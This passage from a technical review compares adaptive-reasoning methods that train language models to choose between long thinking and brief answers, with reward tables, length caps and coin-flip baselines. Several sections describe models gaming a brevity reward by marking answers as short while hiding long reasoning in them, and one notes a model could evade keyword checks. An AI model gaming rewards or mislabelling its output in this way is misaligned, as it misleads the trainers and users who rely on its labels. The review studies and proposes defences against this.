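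The best evidence that the reward is responsible comes from Gan and colleagues, who trained the same model with their defence and with AutoThink's basic reward instead. With the basic reward, the share of short answers containing words such as "Wait", averaged over three mathematics sets, was 3.9% after 100 updates, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. With the defence, it was 0%, 7.2% and 5.1%. A trainer who stopped the basic-reward run after 100 updates would therefore have seen almost no sign of the problem.

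### Warm-up and a single cap

One defence is a warm-up like the one used for Thinkless. Of all the models that Gan and colleagues tested, Thinkless had the fewest such words in its short answers. But they object that the warm-up used about two million examples, 50 times the number of problems used for reinforcement learning, and that generating the examples took a lot of computation.

They also say that the warm-up damages accuracy, and report that the warmed-up model scores around 10% on AIME 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' own scores after the warm-up, which average about 19% if the model splits its answers evenly between the modes.

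Thinkless's avoidance of long reasoning in its short answers is also less impressive than it looks. On the five sets in this comparison, it marked at most 5% of its answers as short, and a model that answers briefly only on the easiest problems has little to gain from hidden reasoning. The warm-up does not remove the incentive for such reasoning, but it makes long traces after the short token rare at the start, so training has few of them to reinforce. Thinkless also keeps a length weighting for the answer, which AutoThink's loss lacks, and this may help because it favours shorter correct answers.

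Another defence, which takes less compute, is to limit the number of tokens in a short answer. Kassenaar and colleagues use fixed caps in their three-mode model. Gan and colleagues say that AdaptThink uses a single cap for all questions, but Zhang and colleagues describe only a general training limit of about 16,000 tokens.

A single token cap can't fit every question. Before AdaptThink's training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 682 tokens on GSM8K when it reasoned at length, but 1,929 on AIME when forced to answer briefly. A cap of 700 tokens would reject most genuine short answers to AIME problems. Raising the cap to 2,500 would let long reasoning on GSM8K pass as a short answer, even at more than three times its average length.

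AdaptThink's results show the same dependence on difficulty. Gan and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with its default bonus, averaged 4,076 tokens in its short answers to AIME 2024. The original model averaged 2,190 when Zhang and colleagues forced it to answer every AIME problem briefly. The trained model should have used its short mode for the easier problems, so the increase suggests hidden reasoning, although the two evaluations had different length limits.

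### A cap for each question

TNT, the method of Gan and colleagues, sets the cap from the model's own long responses. In these responses, the final solution after the closing tag normally contains the steps that lead to the answer, without the false starts, so its length suggests how long an answer without extended reasoning should be.

For each question $x$, the trainer counts the tokens $h_j$ in the final solution of each of the $n$ long rollouts. The cap on a short answer is

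$$L(x) = \omega\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j .$$

Gan and colleagues set ω to 2, to avoid punishing a short answer that is only slightly longer than usual. If the group has no long rollouts, the cap is 1,000 tokens. The rewards are then:

| Response | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 |
| Short, within the cap | 2 | −1 |
| Short, over the cap | −2 | −2 |

Suppose the final solutions in four long rollouts have 400, 450, 500 and 650 tokens. Their mean is 500, so the cap is 1,000. A correct answer marked short gets a reward of 2 if it has 600 tokens, but −2 if it has 3,000. The 3,000-token answer would have received 1 if marked long. The cap affects only the reward, so nothing cuts off a longer answer once the model is in use.

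Gan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model this way and compared it with published versions of the other methods. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, Minerva, AMC 2023 and Olympiad. Thinkless gave no short answers on the two AIME sets, so its short-answer average covers only the other three.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens, all answers | Tokens, marked short | Tokens, marked long |
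|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 12,736 | none | 12,736 |
| Thinkless | 36.1% | 8,373 | 402 | 8,761 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 36.1% | 5,104 | 2,281 | 9,104 |
| AutoThink, first stage | 34.5% | 8,140 | 5,876 | 9,712 |
| AutoThink, final stage | 40.0% | 6,352 | 2,570 | 7,413 |
| TNT | 41.0% | 5,893 | 837 | 6,736 |

TNT's answers marked as short really are short, and it has the highest accuracy. With other starting models, it also raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.2% with 52% fewer tokens, and DeepScaleR's rose from 43.0% to 43.5% with 41% fewer.

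But little of the token reduction in the table comes from the short mode. TNT marked under 2% of its AIME answers as short, and no more than about 30% on any of the five sets. Its long responses shrank by almost half, although the reward has no length penalty for them. The 16,000-token limit during training probably caused much of this, because the original model's AIME responses averaged more than that. TNT's cap on short answers helped keep long reasoning out of them but contributed less to the overall reduction.

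The cap also relies on final solutions being concise. Zhang and colleagues measured their length on the test questions that AdaptThink answered briefly. Solutions from the original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 321 tokens, close to the 341 of a forced short answer. Those from the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 1,799, against 665 for a forced short answer. A cap of twice 1,799 tokens would leave room for a good deal of hidden reasoning. Because the cap is twice the mean, one very long solution can also raise it substantially. Three solutions of 400 tokens and one of 8,000 would give a cap of 4,600, whereas a cap of twice the median would be 800.

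A group with only short answers gets the fixed cap of 1,000 tokens, which has the same weakness as a single cap. Such groups are most likely on easy questions, where a whole reasoning trace may fit within 1,000 tokens.

### Counting the word "wait"

To estimate how much hidden reasoning remained, Gan and colleagues counted the short answers that contained words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Double-Check". For TNT, the share was below 10% on all five sets. Thinkless had a lower rate, AdaptThink a higher one and AutoThink the highest. TNT's rate on AIME means little because it gave so few short answers there, so Gan and colleagues left AIME out of their comparison with the undefended reward.

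A word count can also suggest hidden reasoning where there is none. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on the final solutions that the original models wrote after an ordinary trace. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 9.5% of these solutions contained one of the words, compared with 7.9% of AdaptThink's short answers. A rate below 10% may therefore be normal for a model of this size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was only 0.7% in the original solutions and 4.2% in AdaptThink's short answers, which suggests that a small share of those short answers do contain hidden reasoning.

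Zhang and colleagues suggest giving no reward to answers marked as short that contain hidden thinking. If the trainer detected hidden thinking by looking for words that signal it, the model could earn the reward by dropping those words and keeping the reasoning. A count of the same words would then wrongly suggest that the hidden thinking had stopped. A length cap is harder to satisfy without writing less.

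### Qwen3 with thinking turned off

Hidden reasoning can appear even when the user chooses the mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* tested Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off and compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a reasoning mode. The last column compares how often Qwen3-8B used words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in its two modes.

| Test set | Qwen2.5, tokens | Qwen3 off, tokens | Qwen3 on, tokens | Reflection words, off as a share of on |
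|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 703 | 958 | 4,384 | 0.8% |
| GPQA | 775 | 1,365 | 7,451 | 0.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 | 1.5% |

The switch clearly works to a large extent, since it removed about 99% of the reflection words. But a language model acting as a judge found implicit reasoning in 92–100% of the answers that three Qwen3 models wrote with thinking off. The results differ because the judge counted any step-by-step reasoning outside the thinking section, including an ordinary worked solution. The paper's sample question even includes the instruction to "reason step by step". The judge's result therefore shows that Qwen3 works through problems in its visible answers, but it doesn't establish hidden exploration and backtracking.

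A training experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of a leak. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned only from short answers, it averaged 430 tokens on MATH-500, scored 53.1% and never used a reflection word. When it learned from a mixture of long and short answers, its short mode averaged 2,971 tokens, scored 77.4% and used 64,622 reflection words, more than half as many as its long mode. This was supervised training, so the leak can begin without a brevity bonus. The paper's first version also reports a smaller effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose short answers grew from 510 tokens to 770 while its accuracy doubled to 42.8%.

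*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* then varied the training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the effect on its short answers to MATH-500.

| Change in training | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for each mode (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
| Two short examples for each long one, instead of a nearly even mix (80,000) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
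| Long examples first, then a mixture (80,000) | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |
| Long examples first, then a mixture (140,000) | 776 → 586 | 63.9% → 63.6% |

More data helped most, though mainly on mathematics, the subject of the training questions. On GPQA, answers marked as short still averaged 4,583 tokens with the largest set. Using different questions for the two modes barely changed the length of the Llama model's answers. Training in two phases shortened answers at every dataset size but lowered their accuracy by 11 to 19 points with the three smaller sets. The paper suggests that without separate phases, long examples dominate the updates and interfere with learning to be brief, but it did not test this explanation.

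The recommended recipe combines the largest set with two phases. Compared with a single phase on 80,000 examples, it reduced the length of short answers on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy. The count of reflection words is noisy, and another evaluation of the recipe found 1,535. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, the recipe halved the length of short answers but lowered their accuracy from 81.0% to 60.6%, apparently because the leaked reasoning had been producing many of the right answers.

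### When a short answer needs several steps

Some questions need written working even in an honest short answer. Gan and colleagues give the example of simplifying

$$3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac13}}$$

and adding the numerator and denominator of the result. The calculation runs from the inside out, through 10/3 and 33/10 to 109/33, which gives 142. TNT's model did this in the short mode with 579 tokens. The original model used 1,342 tokens for its trace and another 479 for the final solution.

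Twice 479 is 958, so the short answer would pass a cap based on that solution. It would probably pass a search for "wait" too, but the judge used on Qwen3 might well label it implicit reasoning. Unlike in the coffee-shop example, each step leads to the next, with no abandoned attempts or second thoughts, a difference that length measures only roughly.

Mistakes in the cap matter because a short answer that exceeds it gets a reward of −2. Suppose short answers with no hidden reasoning are right 80% of the time on a question, and long ones 95% of the time. If all the short answers stay within the cap, their expected reward is 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4, compared with 0.95 for long ones. If a fraction $f$ of the short answers exceed the cap, whether right or wrong, the expected reward falls to $1.4 - 3.4f$. Once more than about 13% exceed it, training favours the long mode on a question that the short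 mode answers well. This may be one reason TNT uses its short mode less than AutoThink does, although removing mislabelled answers would also reduce use of the short mode.

The label matters to a user who forces the short mode to get a quick reply and then waits for 8,668 tokens, to a developer who hides the thinking section and expects the rest to be a clean solution, and to a trainer who rewards brevity and doesn't get it. Someone who pays for tokens might not care about the label, because AutoThink still saved tokens overall. Penalizing each token, as *e1* does, would remove the incentive to mislabel, because reasoning in the answer would be penalized as much as reasoning in the thinking section.

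## Does the learned choice follow the difficulty of the question?

The right mode depends on how much long reasoning would help, which is not the same as how hard the question is. If $A_L(x)$ and $A_S(x)$ are the model's chances of being right in the long and the short mode, the gain from long reasoning is

$$g(x) = A_L(x) - A_S(x).$$

A good policy reasons at length when this gain is worth the extra tokens. The gain is small on easy questions, which the short mode already gets right, and on questions that neither mode can solve. But it can be very large on some simple tasks. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a Qwen model that had to find the record at a given position in a long list was right 13% of the time without thinking and 98% with it. Thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the character-level tasks in *SyntaxBench* (2026), such as checking which letters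 a string contains, when the prompt included one example.

Papers on adaptive reasoning often report that their model reasons at length more often on harder tests. This is weak evidence that the model chooses well. It could show this pattern just by recognising the style of competition problems, and within each test it might still choose at random which problems to reason about at length.

### A coin flip with the same long share

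A stricter comparison asks how well the model would do if it used each mode equally often but assigned the questions at random. Suppose it reasons at length on a fraction $q$ of a test, and scores $a_L$ when forced to use the long mode throughout and $a_S$ when forced to use the short mode. A coin flip with the same long share would score

$$q\,a_L + (1-q)\,a_S .$$

The model's actual accuracy is the average of $p(x)A_L(x) + (1-p(x))A_S(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its probability of choosing the long mode. Subtracting the coin flip leaves the covariance of this probability and the gain:

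$$\text{accuracy} - \text{coin flip} = \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(p(x),\, g(x)\bigr).$$

This is positive if the model tends to reason at length where that helps most, and zero if $p(x)$ is the same for every question, regardless of the model's accuracy.

The formula is exact only if both forced scores come from the finished model. Papers usually give them for the model before reinforcement learning, so the difference also includes any change in the answers. If a model answers 5% of questions briefly, its choices can't move its score more than five points from what it would get by always reasoning. Any larger change must come from better or worse answers, or from chance. The papers discussed below don't report a coin-flip baseline, but it can be calculated from their published scores.

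### Thinkless on four tests

Fang and colleagues compared Thinkless with the original reasoning model and two routers on four sets of problems, including Minerva Algebra. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens, with the share of questions answered with long reasoning in brackets.

| Test | Original, always long | Random router | 7-billion-parameter router | Thinkless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
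| GSM8K | 83.5%, 1,919 | 82.1%, 1,086 (51%) | 85.9%, 563 (2%) | 84.2%, 624 (13%) |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8%, 3,029 | 92.1%, 1,736 (49%) | 92.5%, 795 (6%) | 94.6%, 1,144 (26%) |
| MATH-500 | 86.1%, 5,675 | 76.1%, 3,096 (48%) | 79.5%, 2,748 (25%) | 81.8%, 2,555 (52%) |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0%, 18,063 | 14.7%, 8,093 (56%) | 16.7%, 9,296 (47%) | 27.3%, 7,099 (100%) |

Thinkless reasons at length on 13% of grade-school problems and 100% of competition problems. On MATH-500, it beats a random router with a similar share of long answers by 5.7 points, but this is weaker evidence of sorting by difficulty than it appears, because the random router did worse than it should have. Choosing at random between the original reasoning model and the concise one, with the reasoning model answering 48% of questions, would score 80.9% and use 3,095 tokens. The random router used almost exactly that many tokens but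 scored only 76.1%.

A fairer baseline for Thinkless uses the model's scores after the warm-up on the largest training set, when it was forced to answer in one mode or the other. Choosing between those two modes at random, with long answers as often as Thinkless used them, would score 78.3% on MATH-500. Thinkless scored 3.5 points higher than this baseline on MATH-500, 2.1 points higher on GSM8K and 2.8 points higher on Minerva Algebra. These gains combine the effect of matching the mode to the question with any change reinforcement learning made to the answers, and Fang and colleagues don't give the forced scores for the finished model that would separate the two. Compared with a random choice between the two original models, Thinkless's lead on MATH-500 is only 0.6 points.

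On AIME, Thinkless used the long mode for every problem, so its token savings came entirely from traces that were 61% shorter than the original model's. On MATH-500, the choice of mode probably mattered more. If the two modes had kept the lengths of the original models, choosing the long mode at random, as often as Thinkless did, would have cut usage from 5,675 tokens to about 3,275, roughly three quarters of the actual drop to 2,555.

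The 7-billion-parameter router left both answering models unchanged, so its choices are easier to judge. It beat a coin flip between them by less than one point on each of the three easier sets and scored 2.4 points lower on AIME, a difference of less than one problem. Its lead on GSM8K came from sending 98% of the problems to the concise model. On MATH-500, it picked out problems with long traces. It used 2,748 tokens, while a coin flip would have used 1,960, but scored only 0.9 points higher. It seems to have been better at identifying problems that needed many tokens than problems on which those tokens would help.

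### Several methods from one starting model

Xu and colleagues trained Thinkless, AdaptThink and their own method from the same warmed-up models, so differences in the results don't come from different starting models. At 1.5 billion parameters, their method was 3.7 points more accurate than always reasoning and used 40.6% fewer tokens, averaged over MATH-500 and two years of AIME. At 7 billion, it gained 3.6 points and used 43.9% fewer tokens. The table gives results for the smaller model, with the share of questions answered with long reasoning in brackets.

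| Method | MATH-500 | Coin flip | AIME 2024 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 80.4% (100%) | | 25.7% (100%) | |
| Always short | 60.4% (0%) | | 9.1% (0%) | |
| Warm-up only | 72.3% (58%) | 71.9% | 16.8% (46%) | 16.7% |
| RouteLLM | 76.7% (18%) | 64.1% | 19.8% (69%) | 20.6% |
| AdaptThink | 81.1% (31%) | 66.5% | 25.6% (96%) | 25.0% |
| Thinkless | 78.5% (29%) | 66.1% | 24.5% (97%) | 25.2% |
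| Xu and colleagues | 84.6% (30%) | 66.4% | 28.1% (96%) | 25.1% |

After the warm-up, the model did no better than chance at choosing when to reason at length and when to answer briefly. All three adaptive methods then beat the baseline on MATH-500 by 12 to 18 points. At 7 billion parameters, they beat it by 11 to 14 points on MATH-500 and by 4 to 9 points on AIME.

Sorting can't explain all of this. On AIME 2025, Xu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 5.4% of problems briefly and scored 4.6 points higher than the model that always reasoned. If the answers in each mode had not changed, a gain that large would require nearly every brief answer to be right on a problem that long reasoning got wrong. It is much more likely that the long answers improved. The three methods also reason at length on nearly the same share of problems in every test, so their scores may differ more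 because of how well they answer than because of how often they reason at length.

The short answers may have improved partly because they included more reasoning. In one of Xu and colleagues' AIME examples, the model selects the short mode, compares one approach with another that might be easier, and reaches the right answer after 2,977 tokens.

RouteLLM's result is also a reason to think the coin-flip baseline may be too low. This router chose between separate models without training them to answer better, yet it scored 12.6 points above the coin flip on MATH-500. For sorting alone to produce that gain, almost nine in ten of the problems it sent to the long mode would have to be ones that only the long mode solved. Such problems should have longer traces than average, but RouteLLM used 3,862 tokens, almost the same as the 3,814 expected from a coin flip. Perhaps the router's concise model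 was better than the one in the "always short" row. If so, a coin flip between the router's own models would score higher than 64.1%.

### When short answers are more accurate than long ones

Xu and colleagues report that their trained model was more accurate on the questions it answered briefly than on those it answered at length. They take this as a sign that it selects the more suitable mode. The result does show that the model uses the short mode for easier questions, because that mode is much less accurate than the long one when both answer the same questions.

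But sorting by difficulty can be worse than not sorting at all. Take an invented test with three kinds of question:

| Question | Share of test | Right in short mode | Right in long mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Very hard | 30% | 5% | 5% |

Three policies might each reason at length on 30% of the questions.

| Questions that get long reasoning | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of short answers | Accuracy of long answers |
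|---|---|---|---|
| The medium ones | 66.5% | 56.4% | 90% |
| A random 30% | 60.2% | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| The very hard ones | 57.5% | 80% | 5% |

The worst policy is the only one whose short answers are more accurate than its long ones. It follows difficulty perfectly but gains nothing from its long traces. Under the best policy, long answers are more accurate than short ones. Xu and colleagues' model is clearly better than the worst policy, since it beats always reasoning, but the higher accuracy of its short answers doesn't show how close it comes to the best policy.

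### Qwen3 before and after training the choice

RPO, the method of Kim and colleagues, is easier to assess because it trains only the control token, so the answers in each mode should change little. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% in the long mode and 25.4% in the short mode before training. After RPO it used the long mode 56.4% of the time, so a coin flip would give

$$0.564 \times 74.4 + 0.436 \times 25.4 = 53.0.$$

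The model scored 52.9%.

| Model | Test | Long share | Accuracy | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 25.0% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 56.4% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 53.1% | 42.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 31.8% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 93.8% | 43.8% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 96.3% | 31.7% | 37.1% |

After the warm-up alone, Qwen3-8B's choice between long reasoning and a brief answer was within half a point of a coin flip on all three tests. With RPO, the model learned to match its choice to the difficulty of MATH-500 problems to some extent, but not of AIME problems. It answered nearly half of the AIME problems briefly, although long reasoning was 44 to 49 points more accurate on them.

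The smaller model gains less than one point over a coin flip on two of the tests and loses on the third, although it looks much better by its long share, which is 32% on MATH-500 and about 95% on AIME. The difference in long share between the tests added only about 1.6 points of average accuracy, because long reasoning also helps on MATH-500 (by 18 points, compared with 27 and 33 on AIME). On AIME 2025, the model scored 6.4 points lower than it did before training when it always reasoned at length. It answered only 3.7% of the problems briefly, so some of the loss must come from worse long answers or from chance.

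Kim and colleagues also measured both forced modes after RPO, so the comparison for Qwen3-8B can be corrected. Its average over the three tests had fallen by 1.3 points in the long mode and 0.8 in the short mode. Lowering the coin flip's score to reflect these drops raises the gain from sorting within tests from 0.5 to about 1.5 points. The correction can also reduce the gain, as it might for EXAONE 4.0, with 1.2 billion parameters. That model reasoned at length slightly less often on AIME than on MATH-500 but beat the coin flip by four to five points on each test. In a second version of that experiment, the warm-up raised the short mode's average from 37.6% to 43.5%, and an improvement of that size would account for most of the apparent sorting.

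Kim and colleagues also examined the choice by varying a threshold on the control token's probability in the finished Qwen3-8B model. The first and last rows below come from the forced modes, and accuracy is averaged over the three mathematics tests.

| Long share | Accuracy | Points gained per extra point of long share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.6% | |
| 38.1% | 60.8% | 0.48 |
| 44.8% | 62.0% | 0.18 |
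| 52.3% | 62.5% | 0.07 |
| 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 77.3% | 0.36 |

The values in the last column fall at first, then jump at the end. They would keep falling if the model ranked questions by how much long reasoning would help. The model most strongly preferred the short mode on the last 40% of questions to switch, yet long reasoning would have helped on these far more than on the questions just before them. Some of them are presumably harder than they look. At a long share of 60%, the model does slightly worse on the pooled tests than choosing the mode at random would (63.4%).

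Kim and colleagues' calibration test found only a weak link between the short token's probability and accuracy, but this result is harder to interpret. Most probabilities were low on AIME 2025, while those on MATH-500 were more spread out. Even if probability matched accuracy perfectly, that would not show that the model chooses well. If both modes are right 60% of the time on a question, the short mode saves tokens without lowering accuracy, so the model should choose it every time, not 60% of the time. A more useful check would compare the long token's probability with the measured gain $g(x)$.

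### Running both modes on every question

The most direct test is to force the finished model into each mode several times on every question, then let it choose. This gives estimates of $A_S(x)$ and $A_L(x)$, from which an evaluator can calculate the accuracy lost through poor choices:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(A_S(x), A_L(x)\bigr) - A_{\text{chosen}}(x)\bigr].$$

The evaluator can also count the extra tokens the model spent on long reasoning where the short mode was at least as accurate. Reporting these two numbers separately helps because a user may care much more about one than the other.

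Kim and colleagues ran both modes on RPO's training questions and sorted the outcomes for Qwen3-8B into four groups.

| Difficulty | Both right | Only long right | Only short right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.5% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 42.3% | 28.4% | 4.1% | 25.2% |
| Hard | 8.6% | 45.7% | 2.3% | 43.4% |

Even among the hard questions, only 45.7% needed long reasoning for a right answer. A perfect chooser would use the long mode only on those questions and get 56.6% of all the hard questions right, compared with 54.3% if it always used the long mode. It would avoid long reasoning mostly by recognising questions that neither mode can solve. These would be even more common if Kim and colleagues had not filtered out questions that the long mode rarely got right.

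This perfect chooser picks the better answer in hindsight, so it benefits from luck and no real model could match it. Suppose each mode gets one attempt at every question and independently has a 50% chance of being right. Choosing in hindsight would score 75%, but no choice of mode made in advance could score above 50%. An evaluator can avoid counting this luck by running each mode several times, using some of the attempts to decide which mode is better, and scoring that choice on the rest.

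*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* also runs both modes on every question, to measure how often the model picks the better one, a metric it calls Hybrid Accuracy. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34.2% to 71.9%. Before reinforcement learning, it reasoned at length on nearly every problem, so the score of 34.2% suggests that the long mode was better on only about a third of them. A model that always answered briefly would then have scored around 66%, which is a more suitable baseline than the 50% of a random choice. The trained model may be only about six points above that baseline, or even less if training also improved the short mode. Hybrid Accuracy also counts all wrong choices equally, whether they waste a few hundred tokens or lose a correct answer.

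Evaluators can apply the same idea in the middle of a trace. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) stopped models at checkpoints and compared their answers at that point with their answers after further reasoning. On 372 problems, continuing corrected 26.6% of Qwen3's wrong answers and made 1.4% of its right answers wrong. At these average rates, more reasoning raises accuracy as long as the chance that the current answer is right is below 95%. For a DeepSeek model, the rates were 18.9% and 1.9%, which puts the threshold at about 91%. Stopping early to avoid mistakes therefore makes sense only when the model is almost certainly right, and the main reason to stop early is to use fewer tokens.

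### Beyond mathematics and small models

Nearly all the results concern mathematics, and the largest trained model among them has 8 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues also tested their method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after training it only on mathematics. It reasoned at length on 69% of the questions and scored 50.4%, compared with 47.5% for always reasoning and 43.7% for choosing the mode by coin flip. Its average response shrank from 24,135 tokens to 11,826. A coin flip would have used about 19,100, so most of the saving came from writing less within each mode. The comparison leaves out Thinkless and AdaptThink, and the paper doesn't state the size of the model.

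Kim and colleagues' results outside mathematics are less encouraging. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B averaged 45.4% after RPO, choosing the long mode 61% of the time, while a coin flip between its forced modes at that stage would have scored 46.5%. Before RPO, it averaged 30.7%, below both its forced long mode (52.0%) and its forced short mode (34.0%). Bad choices alone could hardly produce a score below both modes, so the responses it wrote freely probably differed from those in either forced mode. Its recovery after RPO may therefore have little to do with sorting questions by difficulty.

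*HRBench* covers much larger models and includes MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA and two sets of programming problems. Most of its models were not trained to choose how much to reason. They were either prompted to choose or acted as their own router, first judging the question in a separate step. The table shows four models whose thinking can be switched on or off, with average token counts in brackets.

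| Model | Always thinking | Never thinking | Prompted to choose | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8% (26,600) | 18.7% (14,000) | 13.2% (29,200) | 14.0% (24,700) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.9% (16,400) | 52.4% (5,500) | 57.6% (12,400) | 54.0% (14,300) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | 67.4% (3,200) | 63.7% (1,700) | 74.7% (3,300) | 68.9% (2,700) |
| Kimi-K2.5, 1.1 trillion | 73.9% (8,900) | 72.3% (2,400) | 80.8% (7,400) | 77.8% (7,400) |

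(The paper prints averages for Qwen3.5-9B that are ten points below the mean of its five test scores, so the table gives the mean.)

A model that chose at random whether to think would score between the first two columns. The three larger models score above that range both when prompted and when routed. Kimi-K2.5's lead of 3.9 points with routing is the best sign that a very large model can judge which questions need reasoning. The prompted results are harder to interpret, because a prompt also changes how the model answers. For example, on GPQA, a prompt for concise reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 53.0% to 69.7% with thinking turned off throughout.

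Even the routed results may reflect differences between subjects more than between questions. Qwen3.5-9B did worse on programming with thinking on (21.6% against 35.9% on LiveCodeBench), perhaps because many traces hit the 32,768-token limit. Using thinking only for AIME, and not for the other four tests, would have given an average score of 55.7% with about 7,500 tokens. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but it scores higher than the model's own routing with about half the tokens. On LiveCodeBench, where thinking lowered the score, the router used almost as many tokens as always thinking did.

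*HRBench* also trained the 9-billion-parameter router on mathematics while leaving the answering model unchanged. Average tokens fell from 14,300 to 5,000, and accuracy rose by about half a point. But on AIME the trained router averaged 7,100 tokens, compared with 12,800 for the model with thinking turned off. Choosing only between thinking on and thinking off could not produce an average that low, so the saving probably came from the router's third option, thinking within a token limit.

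Other tests show that the choice still matters for stronger models. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which asks models to classify astronomical images, thinking raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B by 7 to 12 points. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions from 72 domains and on hard reasoning tasks, and found none that was both accurate and economical with tokens. Thinking models often spent hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions with no benefit, while models without thinking fell short on the hard ones.

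An agent faces a harder problem than making a single choice at the start of a response, because it must decide at every step how much to reason and when to use a tool. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) examined one agent on MATH-500 and on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. It found that the agent sometimes reasoned too much and sometimes too little, and that the more common error differed between the two tests. Reasoning too much used more tokens and tools without a matching improvement in results, while reasoning too little led to wrong or incomplete solutions.

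## More than two modes, and effort settings in released models

A model with two modes must either answer almost at once or write a full reasoning trace, even when a few lines of working would do. Extra modes could fit the effort to the question more closely, but they are harder to keep in use. If a model uses all its modes equally often and samples eight rollouts per question, the rollouts will lack at least one mode for fewer than 1% of questions with two modes, 12% with three, and 38% with four.

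Training otherwise moves probability between modes in the same way as before. Let $\pi_m$ be the probability of mode $m$ on a question and $u_m$ its expected reward. If every control token has the same weight, the expected push on that mode's logit is

$$\pi_m\Bigl(u_m - \sum_j \pi_j u_j\Bigr).$$

A mode becomes more common as long as its reward is above the model's current average, and that average rises as the better modes become more common. A mode that is second best on every question may therefore spread at first and then disappear. A middle option lasts only if it is the best choice for some questions.

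### Four answer formats

In *ARM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to use four formats: a direct answer with no reasoning, a short chain of reasoning, reasoning written as code, and a long reasoning trace. They first warmed up the models on 10,800 questions, each with a correct solution in all four formats. They then applied reinforcement learning on 19,800 other questions, ranging from everyday common sense to competition mathematics.

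After the warm-up, the models spread their answers fairly evenly over the formats, regardless of how hard the question was. They used direct answers most and long traces least, although only 35.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's direct answers to medium-difficulty questions were correct. Ordinary GRPO then shifted the models to long traces within about 10 updates.

This is the opposite of the collapse in Thinkless, probably because of the reward. Wu and colleagues gave every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, with no brevity bonus, so the most accurate format received the most reward. Their version of GRPO also divided by response length, but this did not keep the brief formats from falling out of use. The formats also differed less in length than those in Thinkless. On competition mathematics, the finished 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,220 tokens in the long format and 633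 in the short one.

To prevent the collapse, Wu and colleagues multiplied the reward of each right answer by a factor that is larger for rarer formats. If $F_i$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group use the same format as rollout $i$, the factor at update $t$ of $T$ simplifies to

$$\alpha_i(t) = 1 + \left(\frac{G}{F_i} - 1\right)\cdot\frac{1+\cos(\pi t/T)}{2}.$$

The last fraction falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. Suppose a group has eight right answers, seven with long reasoning and one with short. At the start, the short one gets a reward of 8 and each long one gets 1.14. Halfway through, the rewards are 4.5 and 1.07, and at the end they are all 1.

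At the start of training, this scaling gives each format a fixed total reward that doesn't depend on how often the model used it. If $a_m$ is a format's accuracy in the group, its rewards add up to $G a_m$. Subtracting the group's mean leaves no push on any format when the share of each is

$$f_m = \frac{a_m}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Training therefore first moves the model towards using each format in proportion to its accuracy. This calculation ignores length weighting, and dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the effect within a group but not its direction. When Wu and colleagues forced the finished 7-billion-parameter model to use each format on GSM8K, direct answers were right 22.9% of the time, short reasoning 85.0%, code 84.2% and long traces 91.8%. In proportion to those accuracies, the model would answer directly 8% of the time and use each of the other formats about 30%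 of the time.

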